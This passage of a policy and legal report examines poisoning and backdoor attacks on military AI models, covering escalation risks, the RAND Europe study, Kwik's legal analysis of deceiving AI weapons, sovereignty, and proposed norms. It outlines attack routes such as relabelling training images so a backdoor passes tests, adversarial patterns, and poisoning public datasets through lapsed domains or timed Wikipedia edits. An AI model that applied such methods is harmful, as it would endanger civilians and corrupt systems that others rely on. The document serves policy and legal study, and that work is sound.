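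An attack aimed at a military target may also harm civilians. A campaign to poison Chinese language models would be particularly hard to contain because anyone can download some of those models, including programmers in the attacker's own country. Homeland Security Newswire warns that poisoned data meant to fool a targeting system could lead to economic losses and civilian harm. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that keeping military data and models in commercial data centres makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and harm to civilians harder to contain.

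Lohn also warned that attacks could alienate the people who build AI, whom US security agencies were trying to recruit. Military work has alienated them before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on AI for the US military drone programme, some resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The effect did not last, as Google now supplies a chatbot to GenAI.mil. Covert poisoning might cause deeper resentment, though, because it could damage products and datasets that the same companies and researchers use. Conti's ideas for recruiting insiders would add to the problem. Conti notes that more than 90% of Chinese students who earn AI doctorates in the United States stay there, and sees opportunities for covert work in such international networks. If such work became known, Chinese researchers could come under suspicion in both countries.

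### One poisoned model, two outcomes

The same operation can support both the case for using these attacks and the case for restraint. Suppose a country poisons the model that an enemy uses to pick out military trucks from the air. The enemy does not strike trucks that the model misses, but it may strike buses if the model starts to mistake them for trucks.

Both can happen at once. Suppose an area contains 50 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Before the attack, the model finds 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles. After crude poisoning, it finds 60% of the trucks and wrongly flags 4% of the civilian vehicles.

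| | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 45 | 10 |
| After poisoning | 30 | 40 |

The operation has protected 15 trucks and put 30 more civilian vehicles on the enemy's list. Human reviewers might remove many of these vehicles, but would have less time to check each one if the list grew longer.

A precise backdoor could avoid this. If the model overlooks only trucks with a painted mark, its treatment of civilian vehicles need not change. Conti similarly recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But it is difficult to make a backdoor that precise in a model the attacker can't test. The vehicle detectors that Liezenga and colleagues poisoned also mislabelled many pictures without the trigger. An attacker who got this result in a war would increase the danger to civilians without gaining a reliable way to fool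 the enemy.

The outcome also depends on how the enemy responds. Commanders who notice the errors may suspend the software and check targets by hand, which could reduce strikes on everyone. They may discover the poisoning, decide that vehicles labelled "bus" could be disguised trucks, and start attacking buses. Or, as Conti concedes, they may keep using a damaged system because it still causes enough destruction. The attacker has some control over the trigger but little over how the enemy responds, and cannot undo the poisoning once the enemy has copied the model to other units. The humanitarian case for poisoning is therefore weak unless the attacker can test the backdoor well and has good reason to expect the enemy to stop using a faulty model.

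### How an attack could worsen a crisis

The larger danger is that tampering with a few models could help start or widen a war. Specialists discuss this danger in terms of strategic stability, which RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating.

In a tense stand-off, one state might secretly tamper with the software its rival uses to watch for missile launchers. Tampering meant to hide launchers could also make the software report fuel trucks as launchers preparing to fire. The rival would then put its forces on alert, the first state would see this and respond, and each side would have real evidence that the other was getting ready to fight. A paper from HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, describes how AI systems could set off such a cycle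 by misreading routine actions as hostile, while leaving leaders less time to think.

Poisoning public information could make the cycle harder to stop. Chinese forces are interested in AI that gathers large amounts of open-source data to support strategic decisions, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*. If the United States poisoned those sources, it might also corrupt its own signals meant to convince Beijing that it was not about to attack.

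Once the victim finds out that its software is unreliable, its leaders may worry that they would miss a real attack, or that other weapons will fail when needed. They could be tempted to strike while they still have forces they trust. The 2020 PLA Daily article expresses a related fear that AI will leave an opponent so little time to decide that each side becomes more inclined to strike first. But doubt can also calm a crisis, since a commander who distrusts a warning may wait for confirmation. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

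Then the victim has to decide whom to blame. Suppose that its warning software normally has ten serious failures a year by accident and one through sabotage. If investigators can't tell the two apart, the chance that a given failure was sabotage is

1 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

If leaders assume that a rival attempts sabotage five times as often during a crisis, their estimate becomes

5 ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 33%

The higher estimate comes entirely from suspicion, since the failure has not changed. Even people who correctly suspect sabotage may blame the wrong culprit. Deniability attracts attackers, but it also makes it harder for an innocent state to prove that it did nothing.

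This sequence is plausible, but no known war has begun this way. The closest known case is the chatbot error that nearly sent US forces onto a Chinese ship. Kunertova reports a more reassuring finding from a workshop about an imagined AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. Experts mostly favoured diplomacy and electronic jamming as the immediate responses, and thought that physical damage, casualties and the choice of target would determine how far a conflict escalated, whether or not AI was involved. But the scenario tested reactions to an attack carried out with AI, so it is weaker evidence of how leaders would act if they no longer trusted their own systems. Kunertova also accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation.

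### The RAND Europe study

RAND Europe examined these dangers for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026). It asked what would happen if someone disrupted, disabled or manipulated AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. Earlier research on AI and strategic stability had mostly considered the effects of AI that works as intended.

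The researchers analysed five scenarios, chosen to illustrate the range of possible consequences. Scenarios can reveal how one event might lead to another, but they can't establish how likely any of it is. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises what the researchers concluded:

- If adversaries and allies believe that British AI is vulnerable, they will have less faith in British defence. The belief can do damage even if it is wrong.
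- These attacks may shift the military balance in favour of the side that attacks.
- Fragile models malfunction without interference, and attacks are hard to attribute, so states may miscalculate or mistrust one another.
- Wider access to the technology gives non-state groups the means to attack, which adds to the number of possible culprits.
- Conventional and nuclear forces share some command and communications systems. Someone who attacks a conventional system could hit a nuclear one by accident and cause escalation.

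The last danger is probably the most serious, because the victim might think the attacker wanted to disable its nuclear forces. The finding about the military balance is less certain. It fits Lohn's view that attacks are easier than defences, but it does not fit the doubts Zhang and colleagues, also at RAND, had about attacks in the field.

RAND Europe recommends treating attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. Governments can carry out some of its proposals on their own. It says they should make military AI, nuclear command and critical infrastructure more robust, with fallback options and recovery plans. They should also train people in foreign policy, defence and security to understand the problem, rather than leave it to technical specialists, and review each significant incident to learn its cause and strategic effects.

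The other proposals depend on working with foreign governments. RAND Europe wants allies to share information about threats, incidents and the difficulty of attribution, and international discussions of military AI to include these attacks. It also recommends that governments decide on red lines and possible responses in advance, and keep communication channels open with competitors and adversaries so that they can clear up a mistake before it causes escalation.

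Sharing information may be the hardest of these to achieve. If a reputation for vulnerable AI weakens deterrence, as the study found, a government has a reason to conceal incidents that its allies need to know about. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries. This is compatible with clear red lines, because a state can hide how a system works and still announce how it would respond to an attack on it.

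### Relying less on vulnerable AI

A state can also reduce the danger on its own by giving its rivals less to attack. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, made this argument in a 2018 white paper, which advised armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, the control of weapons and most command and intelligence work. It also advised them to avoid, until defences improved, any use in which an enemy could directly or indirectly influence a model's inputs. The advice covered systems that leave a person formally in charge but shape the decision through recommendations, which would rule out much of what Maven does.

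EFF was especially worried that automated systems on opposing sides would react to each other in ways no one could predict. It compared this with the 2010 US stock market crash, in which one trader's actions interacted with large-scale automated trading. Markets can usually recover from such failures, but a country may be unable to undo an automated military response. EFF wanted armed forces to agree on limits with their rivals and to share research on making AI predictable. It argued that the United States would be worse off in peacetime if Russia fielded autonomous weapons that behaved unexpectedly.

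EFF still saw good military uses for AI, including logistics, equipment repair and defensive cybersecurity. These uses are less likely to kill someone by mistake, but they can still be attacked, as Lohn's example of the screws and the tank oil shows. An army that runs short of oil because of a poisoned model may have time to notice and correct the error.

The obvious objection is that a cautious army could lose to a faster one. The PLA Daily article calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides might be safer if they held back but no major power dares to fall behind. The US armed forces have not followed EFF's advice, and if they gave up Maven now, they would lose much of the speed and staff savings that made it attractive.

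Kunertova recommends a more modest version of the same idea, in which NATO rehearses with secondary systems. A force that can pass information and choose targets without its main AI loses less when an enemy corrupts that AI, and its commanders have less reason to panic when the AI fails. Keeping those skills takes regular practice and enough trained people, which reduces the savings AI was supposed to bring.

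## What international law forbids and allows

No treaty deals specifically with adversarial examples or data poisoning, so lawyers apply rules written for bombing, spying and disguise. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has detailed rules on deception and attack, but it applies only once a conflict has begun. Peacetime rules are more general, and states disagree about what they mean.

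### The rules of war

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains the protocol's main principles. Distinction requires armed forces to direct their operations at military targets and never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check their targets, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if that harm looks likely to be excessive. These principles also bind states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States, because the principles are part of customary law, which arises from consistent practice that states accept as legally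 required.

Proportionality and most precautions apply only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. In other military operations, commanders must still respect distinction and take "constant care" to spare civilians, but they need not weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same formal way.

Deceiving the enemy is usually lawful. The protocol's examples of permitted ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation (quoted in Price, 2020). The main exception is perfidy, which means persuading an enemy that the law requires him to protect you, with the intention of betraying that trust. For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he raises a white flag to get close enough to shoot. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way.

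### When deceiving a machine becomes an attack

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) works out which side has the attacker's duties when one side tricks an enemy army's AI weapon into firing at the wrong thing.

Kwik first assumes that the weapon's user is the attacker. A side that drops a bomb has carried out an attack even if misdirection makes the bomb miss, and the same is true of a side whose AI weapon fires at a decoy. On this view, the deceiver has only taken a countermeasure against enemy technology, much like a smokescreen.

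But the deceiver may also be making an attack. Since cyber operations became common, lawyers have increasingly judged an act by the violence it causes, even if the act itself, such as placing a sticker or altering a dataset, is not violent. Judging by results alone would make people responsible for harm that nobody could have predicted, so Kwik asks what the deceiver intended and could reasonably foresee. Under this test, a deceiver who intends the weapon to hit something, or can foresee that it will kill, injure or destroy, is attacking through the enemy's weapon and takes on the attacker's duties.

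| What the deceiver wants the enemy's AI to do | Is the deceiver making an attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste shots on anything at all | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook real targets | Usually not |

A party to a conflict may lawfully try to trick an enemy weapon into firing on the enemy's own troops, but it must first consider any civilians near those troops, as it would before ordering a strike directly.

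### Handbags and hidden vehicles

In Kwik's main example, a force makes an enemy weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. The force could do this by handing out bags printed with an adversarial pattern that looks harmless to the people supervising the weapon.

If a deceiver makes bags in a crowded market look like rifles to a weapon because he wants shoppers to die, this is a deliberate attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. A deceiver who only wants the weapon to waste ammunition, and does not care where the shots land, is in much the same legal position, because he can foresee that the weapon will shoot the people carrying the bags. He must therefore apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The plan is very unlikely to satisfy them, since the weapon would be shooting civilians with no military target among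 them. Putting the same pattern on empty sacks in an open field would endanger few civilians and be much closer to using an ordinary decoy.

The weapon's user must still make its systems resilient, monitor them and step in when one starts firing at civilians. These duties cover only tampering that the user could foresee and identify. One side's breach does not excuse the other's, so an army that learns about the tampering can't leave the weapon switched on and blame the enemy for the deaths.

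A pattern that hides a military truck from the same weapon makes the weapon less violent and works like camouflage. For Kwik, it is generally not an attack, though some lawyers would consider it one if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. Even then, the deceiver would have little extra to do, because hiding a truck adds little danger for civilians. This reasoning covers only patterns that do nothing except hide things. If the deceiver can foresee that a fault will hide trucks and also make the weapon mistake buses for trucks, the case is legally closer to that of the handbags.

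### Poisoning, backdoors and foresight

Data poisoning is harder to classify because the harm may come much later. Kwik imagines an operation that makes an enemy weapon more likely to fire. The enemy plans to use the weapon the following month, at a time and place of its own choosing. The deceiver can't sensibly estimate civilian deaths from so little information, so the poisoning is probably not an attack, though it may breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver can choose when and where to show the trigger.

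Crude poisoning with unpredictable effects can therefore avoid the strictest rules more easily than a precise backdoor, even though it may well be more dangerous to civilians.

Kwik's test also goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding 2020 expert study of the law. Under the manual, deceivers are responsible if they choose what the weapon hits, or if they intend it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties stay with the user. Kwik would transfer those duties to the deceiver in this case too, because the user often can't detect the manipulation and otherwise nobody would weigh the danger to civilians.

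The legal scholar William Boothby favours a narrower approach. He calls it a "parry" when a defender turns violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one, and he does not treat the defender as the attacker. Kwik mentions a Second World War case in which false intelligence from Britain led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, although the British presumably wanted only to keep the bombs away from military targets. This looks like a parry under Boothby's approach. But if the same foresight test applied to ordinary deception, British planners who expected the bombs to fall on houses would have had an attacker's duties towards their own citizens. Kwik's rule protects civilians better in the handbag case, but it would also restrict some defensive tricks that armies have long considered lawful.

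Investigators would struggle to prove what a deceiver knew, particularly if someone removed the printed pattern after it had worked. Kwik proposes inferring intent from the design. For example, a backdoor that works only at a chosen moment suggests that its maker wanted the result. The system's user is probably the only party able to reconstruct what went wrong, so it needs good records of how the system behaved. Kwik's framework is most useful to a commander who wants to obey the law and needs to know beforehand which duties apply.

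### Pretending to be protected

Using a pattern that makes a weapon classify a truck as an ambulance could be perfidy. In 2024 Kwik thought the rule probably protected only humans from deception, because a machine merely follows its programming and can't believe anything. Perfidy would be easier to establish if a human operator cancelled a strike because of the false label.

In 2026 Kwik argued the opposite with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War. They imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles broadcasting humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's software recognises the codes and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. They consider this perfidy because the software held fire, as the law requires of a person who sees a genuine medical convoy, and the attacker exploited that.

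Their best argument is that if such tricks were lawful, an army that trained its AI to respect medical vehicles would be more vulnerable than one that did not, and would have a reason to remove the safeguard. They would apply the rule even if the attacker used seemingly random noise that the enemy's model had learned to associate with medical convoys, provided the attacker intended to exploit the mistake. The protocol's wording is against them, since it refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and they rely instead on the rule's purpose. They limit their claim to deliberate deception that ends in human harm, which would exclude a truck that uses a false label only to drive away safely.

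A related trick is to make the enemy's software detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that it cancels a strike as disproportionate. Kwik is inclined to think this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

### Is data a protected object?

When poisoning causes no physical harm, its legal status in war may depend on whether data counts as an "object". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilian objects from attack, but it was written with tangible things in mind. If data is an object, altering it can count as damage, which would make the operation an attack.

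The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential expert study of cyber law, argued that data are not objects because they are intangible. Mačák (2015) argued that they should count as objects, partly because they can be altered and destroyed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has not settled the general question, but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, would leave a serious gap in protection.

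Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had taken a position on whether data are objects. Seven said they are, including France, Germany and Costa Rica. Israel and Denmark disagreed, and the other two wanted further study. States were also divided on whether an operation has to cause physical harm to be an attack. Of the 24 that had mentioned the subject, six broadly thought it does, 12 counted some operations without physical harm as attacks, and six had not committed themselves.

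Suppose one side in a war secretly alters the records used by a civilian model that forecasts electricity demand, and expects no physical damage. Israel and Denmark would not consider this an attack, so the rule of proportionality would not apply, but the duty of constant care still would. A state that regards data as objects would consider it an attack on a civilian object and therefore unlawful. If the records belonged to a medical dosing model and the attacker could foresee injured patients, both groups of states could call it an attack because of that expected harm.

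Poisoning complicates the broader view in two ways. A poisoner may only add false records, which is less obviously damage than deleting or changing existing ones. And a backdoored model keeps working until someone gives it the trigger, so a test based on whether a system has stopped providing its service may not cover it.

The broader view would also restrict attacks on shared datasets. Biggio and Kastelic explain that, if data are objects, an attacker may target only data that actually help the enemy's military effort, and only if destroying them would bring a clear military gain. They call malware indiscriminate if it spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military data. By the same reasoning, an attacker would probably break the law by poisoning a public image collection to reach one army's detector if the attack could not spare the collection's civilian users.

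### Force and coercion in peacetime

Conti's proposal in the Lieber Institute article includes poisoning foreign military AI before any war, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. The UN Charter still prohibits states from using force against one another, unless the other state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the force is in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

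In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen say they think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, since even operations that cause some disruption usually fall below the threshold. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

Another rule prohibits intervention, which means coercing another state over something it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. For Corn and Jensen, whether data poisoning is coercive depends on the intended outcome, not on the corruption of the data itself. Poisoning might qualify if the United States used it to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right, but it might not if it only slowed down a Chinese research project.

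Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, conclude that carefully designed tools could poison China's AI development without crossing any threshold in international law. They compare such sabotage with espionage, which international law does not forbid as such. They add that each case would need its own analysis, with almost no state practice to guide it, and that they are not recommending such operations. They also doubt that China's AI research would give the United States grounds for self-defence or, in most cases, any other legal justification for retaliating. An American operation would therefore probably be lawful only if it stayed below every threshold.

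Their conclusion depends on precision, which an attacker may not achieve with a model it can't test. It also depends on whether tampering with computers in another country breaches that country's sovereignty, a question Corn had already debated. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reports that the experts behind both editions of the *Tallinn Manual* unanimously accepted sovereignty as a rule of international law that states can violate. The first public signs that the Pentagon had begun to doubt this for cyber operations came in a 2016 talk by Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command.

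### Does the law apply too late?

Samuel White objects in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the strongest rules start to apply too late. States have most reason to poison data before a conflict, but the law of armed conflict covers only what they do once it has begun. Even if a poisoned model kills civilians years later, that law does not cover the original tampering. Human rights law may restrict some poisoning of civilian systems, but White thinks it leaves much military tampering unrestricted, because it protects individuals and is hard to apply across borders or when the culprit is unidentified.

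The gap is larger for poisoning that works without a trigger. If a state plants a backdoor in peacetime and shows the model the trigger during a war, the second act falls under the law of armed conflict and, by Kwik's reasoning, is probably an attack. Poisoning without a trigger needs no second act, so the poisoner might have done nothing during the war for that law to cover. The law would still apply to the army using the faulty model.

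White looks to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, for a remedy. Under the clause, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. White would use it to ask whether poisoning could foreseeably harm civilians, whether they depend on the data, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. By that standard, secretly corrupting a hospital's dataset would be objectionable even in peacetime.

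White admits, however, that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict. On the orthodox view, it too has no force before a conflict begins. Even if states agreed to extend it to peacetime, it would provide no precise rules, no way to identify the culprit and no means of enforcement. White's appeal is therefore better understood as a case for changing the law than as an account of what it already forbids.

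White cites Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, as concluding that data poisoning falls within a legal gap. Bobenrieth's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (2025) offers little support for this. It reports on an expert panel about AI-enabled cyber operations during armed conflict, and mentions poisoning only as a danger that armed forces must guard against. The panel thought that AI complicates existing duties without changing how the law applies. For instance, commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and decide whether using it is still lawful. Bobenrieth writes that the question for now is "not where the law is lacking" but whether states will apply it carefully enough. This does not contradict White, whose complaint is about peacetime.

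### Sovereignty and the silent poisoning of a dataset

Sovereignty could fill part of the gap, because some states think a foreign government breaks the law as soon as it enters a computer without permission. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) maps the main positions. The disagreement matters because a state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which in peacetime law are responses that would otherwise be illegal, such as disrupting the culprit's computers to make it stop. Without a breach, the victim is mostly limited to unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats.

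A foreign intelligence service could break into a server, change the labels on 1,000 training pictures and leave. Developers would then train a model on the pictures, and it would pass every test because none of the tests would include the trigger.

| Who holds the position | When a cyber operation breaches sovereignty | Could the victim call the poisoning unlawful and take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|
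| France, the African Union's 55 members and Austria | Whenever a state enters without permission | Yes, from the moment of the break-in |
| Japan and most Western states | When it causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions | Doubtful until the fault causes provable harm |
| United Kingdom | Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule, so an operation must amount to prohibited intervention | Probably not, since the poisoning does not coerce the government |
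| United States | Operations may break the law "in certain circumstances", but it has not said whether sovereignty is a rule | No clear basis |
| China and Russia | Both publicly claim sovereignty over their networks or information | Probably, on their stated principles |

For the case in the second row, a lawyer could argue that a backdoored model has lost some of its function from the start. Kurosaki accepts that this is possible, but notes that the victim could not demonstrate the loss until the fault appeared, perhaps years later. A state can also plead necessity, which excuses some otherwise illegal acts when the state faces a grave and imminent danger, but a hidden fault is poor evidence of such a danger.

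The British and American positions follow from their own spying, because a rule making unauthorised entry unlawful in itself would expose many of their intelligence agencies' operations to legal challenge. But both governments now treat AI as a strategic asset, and the legal freedom they want for their own operations weakens their legal protection against intrusions. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which American, British and Australian drones worked together while engineers retrained the drones' AI models in flight. Kurosaki argues that if an adversary had poisoned that shared system, Britain would have had no clear legal basis for calling the intrusion a breach of sovereignty.

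Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest position, partly because more countries now have AI systems to protect. China and Russia are often accused of the intrusions they condemn, but Kurosaki answers that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it and denying having done so. A state weakens the rule when it claims a right to act that way, as the International Court of Justice explained in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). Britain openly disputes that the rule exists, which by the same test counts against Kurosaki's forecast. The trend is real, but it is too early to say that unauthorised entry is unlawful for every state.

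Even the strictest rule would help a victim only if it discovered the poisoning and could establish who was responsible. The right to respond might also belong to the country where the server stands, which may not be the country whose army uses the model. Some of the cheapest attacks, such as buying lapsed web domains to poison a public image collection, involve no break-in. A rule against unauthorised entry does not clearly forbid such purchases, or posting false text on public pages that developers later collect.

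## Norms and confidence-building measures between states

Even while lawyers disagree about what the law requires, governments can promise restraint, usually through political commitments. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, have the more modest aim of reducing the risk that states misunderstand one another.

### What the UN's cyber norms cover

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states use information and communications technology. The UN General Assembly called on every state to follow them. Two later UN processes acknowledged that commitment, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. No other commitment relevant to attacks on AI has such wide support, but the experts wrote the norms for computer systems in general.

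Under the norm on supply chains, which appears in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions". A backdoored model fits this wording well. A poisoned dataset fits less certainly, because a free collection of pictures may not count as an ICT product, and poisoning that only lowers a model's accuracy adds no hidden function. An adversarial pattern falls outside the norm because the attacker changes the scene in front of the product, not the product itself.

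The norm also says that states should prevent hidden functions, but its wording does not plainly bar them from planting their own. In 2021, a later UN Group of Governmental Experts added guidance on carrying out the earlier recommendations, including measures to prohibit the introduction of such functions. However, a government could read this guidance as applying to its companies but not to its intelligence agencies.

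The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) also recommended that no state conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". This would cover poisoning the records behind an electricity forecast to disrupt the supply, or feeding an adversarial example to a hospital's software to disrupt its operation. It does not cover a pattern that hides an army truck. The norm is harder to apply to shared data, because each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical and is unlikely to choose a public image collection. An attacker who poisoned such a collection to mislead an army's vehicle detector could also deny any intention to harm a relief agency that trained on the same pictures.

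The third relevant norm is that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. This works for a poisoned dataset because the maintainer can remove the bad items. It is harder to apply to adversarial examples because there is usually no patch to share, though a warning about a particular pattern would still help engineers.

UN members could write a norm that directly covers training data. The UN OEWG, a working group open to all members, reaffirmed the norms on supply chains and reporting and allowed for new ones. Its successor, which met from 2021 to 2025, had a mandate that included data security.

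### Declarations on military AI

Newer commitments address military AI explicitly, but they concern how a country develops and uses its own systems. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Endorsing countries' commitments include testing military AI rigorously throughout its life and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A country that tests its detectors against printed adversarial patterns is following the declaration's recommendations, but the declaration does not prohibit poisoning another country's detector.

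The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle.

| Commitment | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States and most of NATO | China, Russia, India |
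| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite, and Israel |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | United States, China |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | 159 states voted for it | Russia and North Korea voted against |

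The 2026 declaration was more concrete than the earlier summit texts, which may be one reason so few countries signed. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies probably also contributed. Even if every country joined, these commitments would do little to restrain attacks on AI, because none includes a promise not to corrupt other countries' models or the data everyone uses.

### Four candidate norms

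Several more specific norms could fill that gap. None exists yet in the form given here, and each extends an older rule or proposal.

| Candidate norm | What it extends |
|---|---|
| Do not poison public or civilian data | The 2015 supply-chain norm, and a 2018 proposal against tampering with products by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts |
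| Do not interfere with AI used in nuclear command | A 2014 proposal by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that the major powers keep out of one another's nuclear command computers |
| Do not use patterns that make civilians look like targets | The law of armed conflict, as Kwik interprets it |
| Notify others of poisoning found in shared data | The 2015 norm on reporting vulnerabilities |

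The Global Commission wanted to stop states and others from tampering with products during development or production if this could substantially harm the stability of cyberspace. It left states free to alter a few devices for espionage or a criminal investigation. A norm on poisoning could make the same distinction by prohibiting the corruption of datasets that civilians also use and leaving attacks on one army's private dataset to other rules. A UN text in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of cyber policies, records a similar proposal by some states to protect the integrity of the internet's "public core". The most widely used training datasets arguably play a comparable role for AI.

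Deciding what counts as poisoning is difficult. Replacing images at expired web addresses and timing false edits to reach a Wikipedia snapshot are fairly clear cases. The Pravda network is a harder case because it publishes propaganda on its own websites, where both people and crawlers can read it. A norm broad enough to forbid this could also help governments justify censoring ordinary political speech. A norm limited to secretly altering other people's data or planting backdoor triggers would avoid that danger but would not cover the Pravda network.

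Nuclear command has a better claim to special treatment, because neither side gains if its rival wrongly believes that missiles are on the way. Governments have already made some promises about their own nuclear systems. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command followed in late 2025, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Human control is not much protection if a poisoned warning system has misled the person deciding, so a promise not to interfere with a rival's warning systems would add a safeguard.

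Such a promise would be hard to keep precisely. A state may not know that its rival uses a certain image model to watch for missile launchers, and the rival will not want to publish a list of its nuclear systems. Some command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a danger RAND Europe raised. An intruder who enters a network to spy also looks much like one who enters to alter data. A norm that forbade only alteration would still allow espionage, but the victim of a break-in might assume the intruder meant to alter data.

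Violations of the norm against patterns that make civilians look like targets leave physical evidence, such as a printed handbag that someone can photograph, keep and test. Kwik explains that the law already forbids the worst uses, but under a simple public ban, investigators would not have to prove what the deceiver intended or foresaw. They would still have to show that the pattern misleads the weapon in question, and the weapon's owner is unlikely to give them access to its model. Tests on publicly available detectors would help only if a pattern that misleads those detectors also misleads the weapon's model.

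*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that the best rules of this kind enforce themselves, because breaking them harms the offender. An army that fakes surrenders, for example, teaches its enemy to refuse genuine ones. An army that uses a pattern to make an ammunition truck look like an ambulance runs a similar risk, since the enemy may stop sparing its ambulances. The handbag pattern carries no such risk because it harms the shoppers rather than the army using it. An army indifferent to their deaths would need some other reason not to use it.

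A notification norm would demand the least restraint from states. The same UN text records states' suggestions of a duty to notify users of significant vulnerabilities, and a government could apply this to poisoned data without giving up any weapon. It might still stay silent, because a warning may reveal how it found the poison and which of its own systems had trained on it. It may also see an advantage in silence when only a rival has trained on the data. A modest version of the norm would require governments to warn the dataset's maintainer privately within a fixed time, without naming a culprit.

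### A precedent from banking

In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, proposed that the G20, a group of major economies, declare that no state should deliberately manipulate financial institutions' data or algorithms. States would also respond to requests to stop such manipulation from their territory. The proposed norm covered altering records but not copying them, so governments could still spy on banks.

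The idea built on existing restraint. In 2013, a review panel appointed by President Obama had recommended that governments not use cyber operations to change the amounts in financial accounts. Banks in rival countries hold claims on one another, so a state that corrupted foreign bank records could damage its own economy.

The G20 never adopted the norm. In March 2017 its finance ministers warned that malicious use of ICT could endanger financial stability. They promised to make financial institutions more resilient, but did not promise to refrain from attacks. In 2020 Carnegie published a broader strategy for protecting the financial system. The UN experts' 2021 report named financial services as an example of critical infrastructure, so the more general 2015 norm on critical infrastructure gives banks some protection.

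A norm on training data would probably be even harder to sustain. A bank can check its ledger against those of the institutions it trades with, but there is often no correct copy of the web to check against. States also depend on each other less for training data than for finance, because they can collect some of their own. Even in finance, shared interest matters little to a state with a small stake in the system. In 2016, hackers whom US authorities linked to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and tampered with its software to hide the transfers.

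### Measures to prevent misunderstanding

Confidence-building measures became prominent after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules for encounters between their warships. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such measures are usually voluntary, which makes them hard to verify but may encourage states to join.

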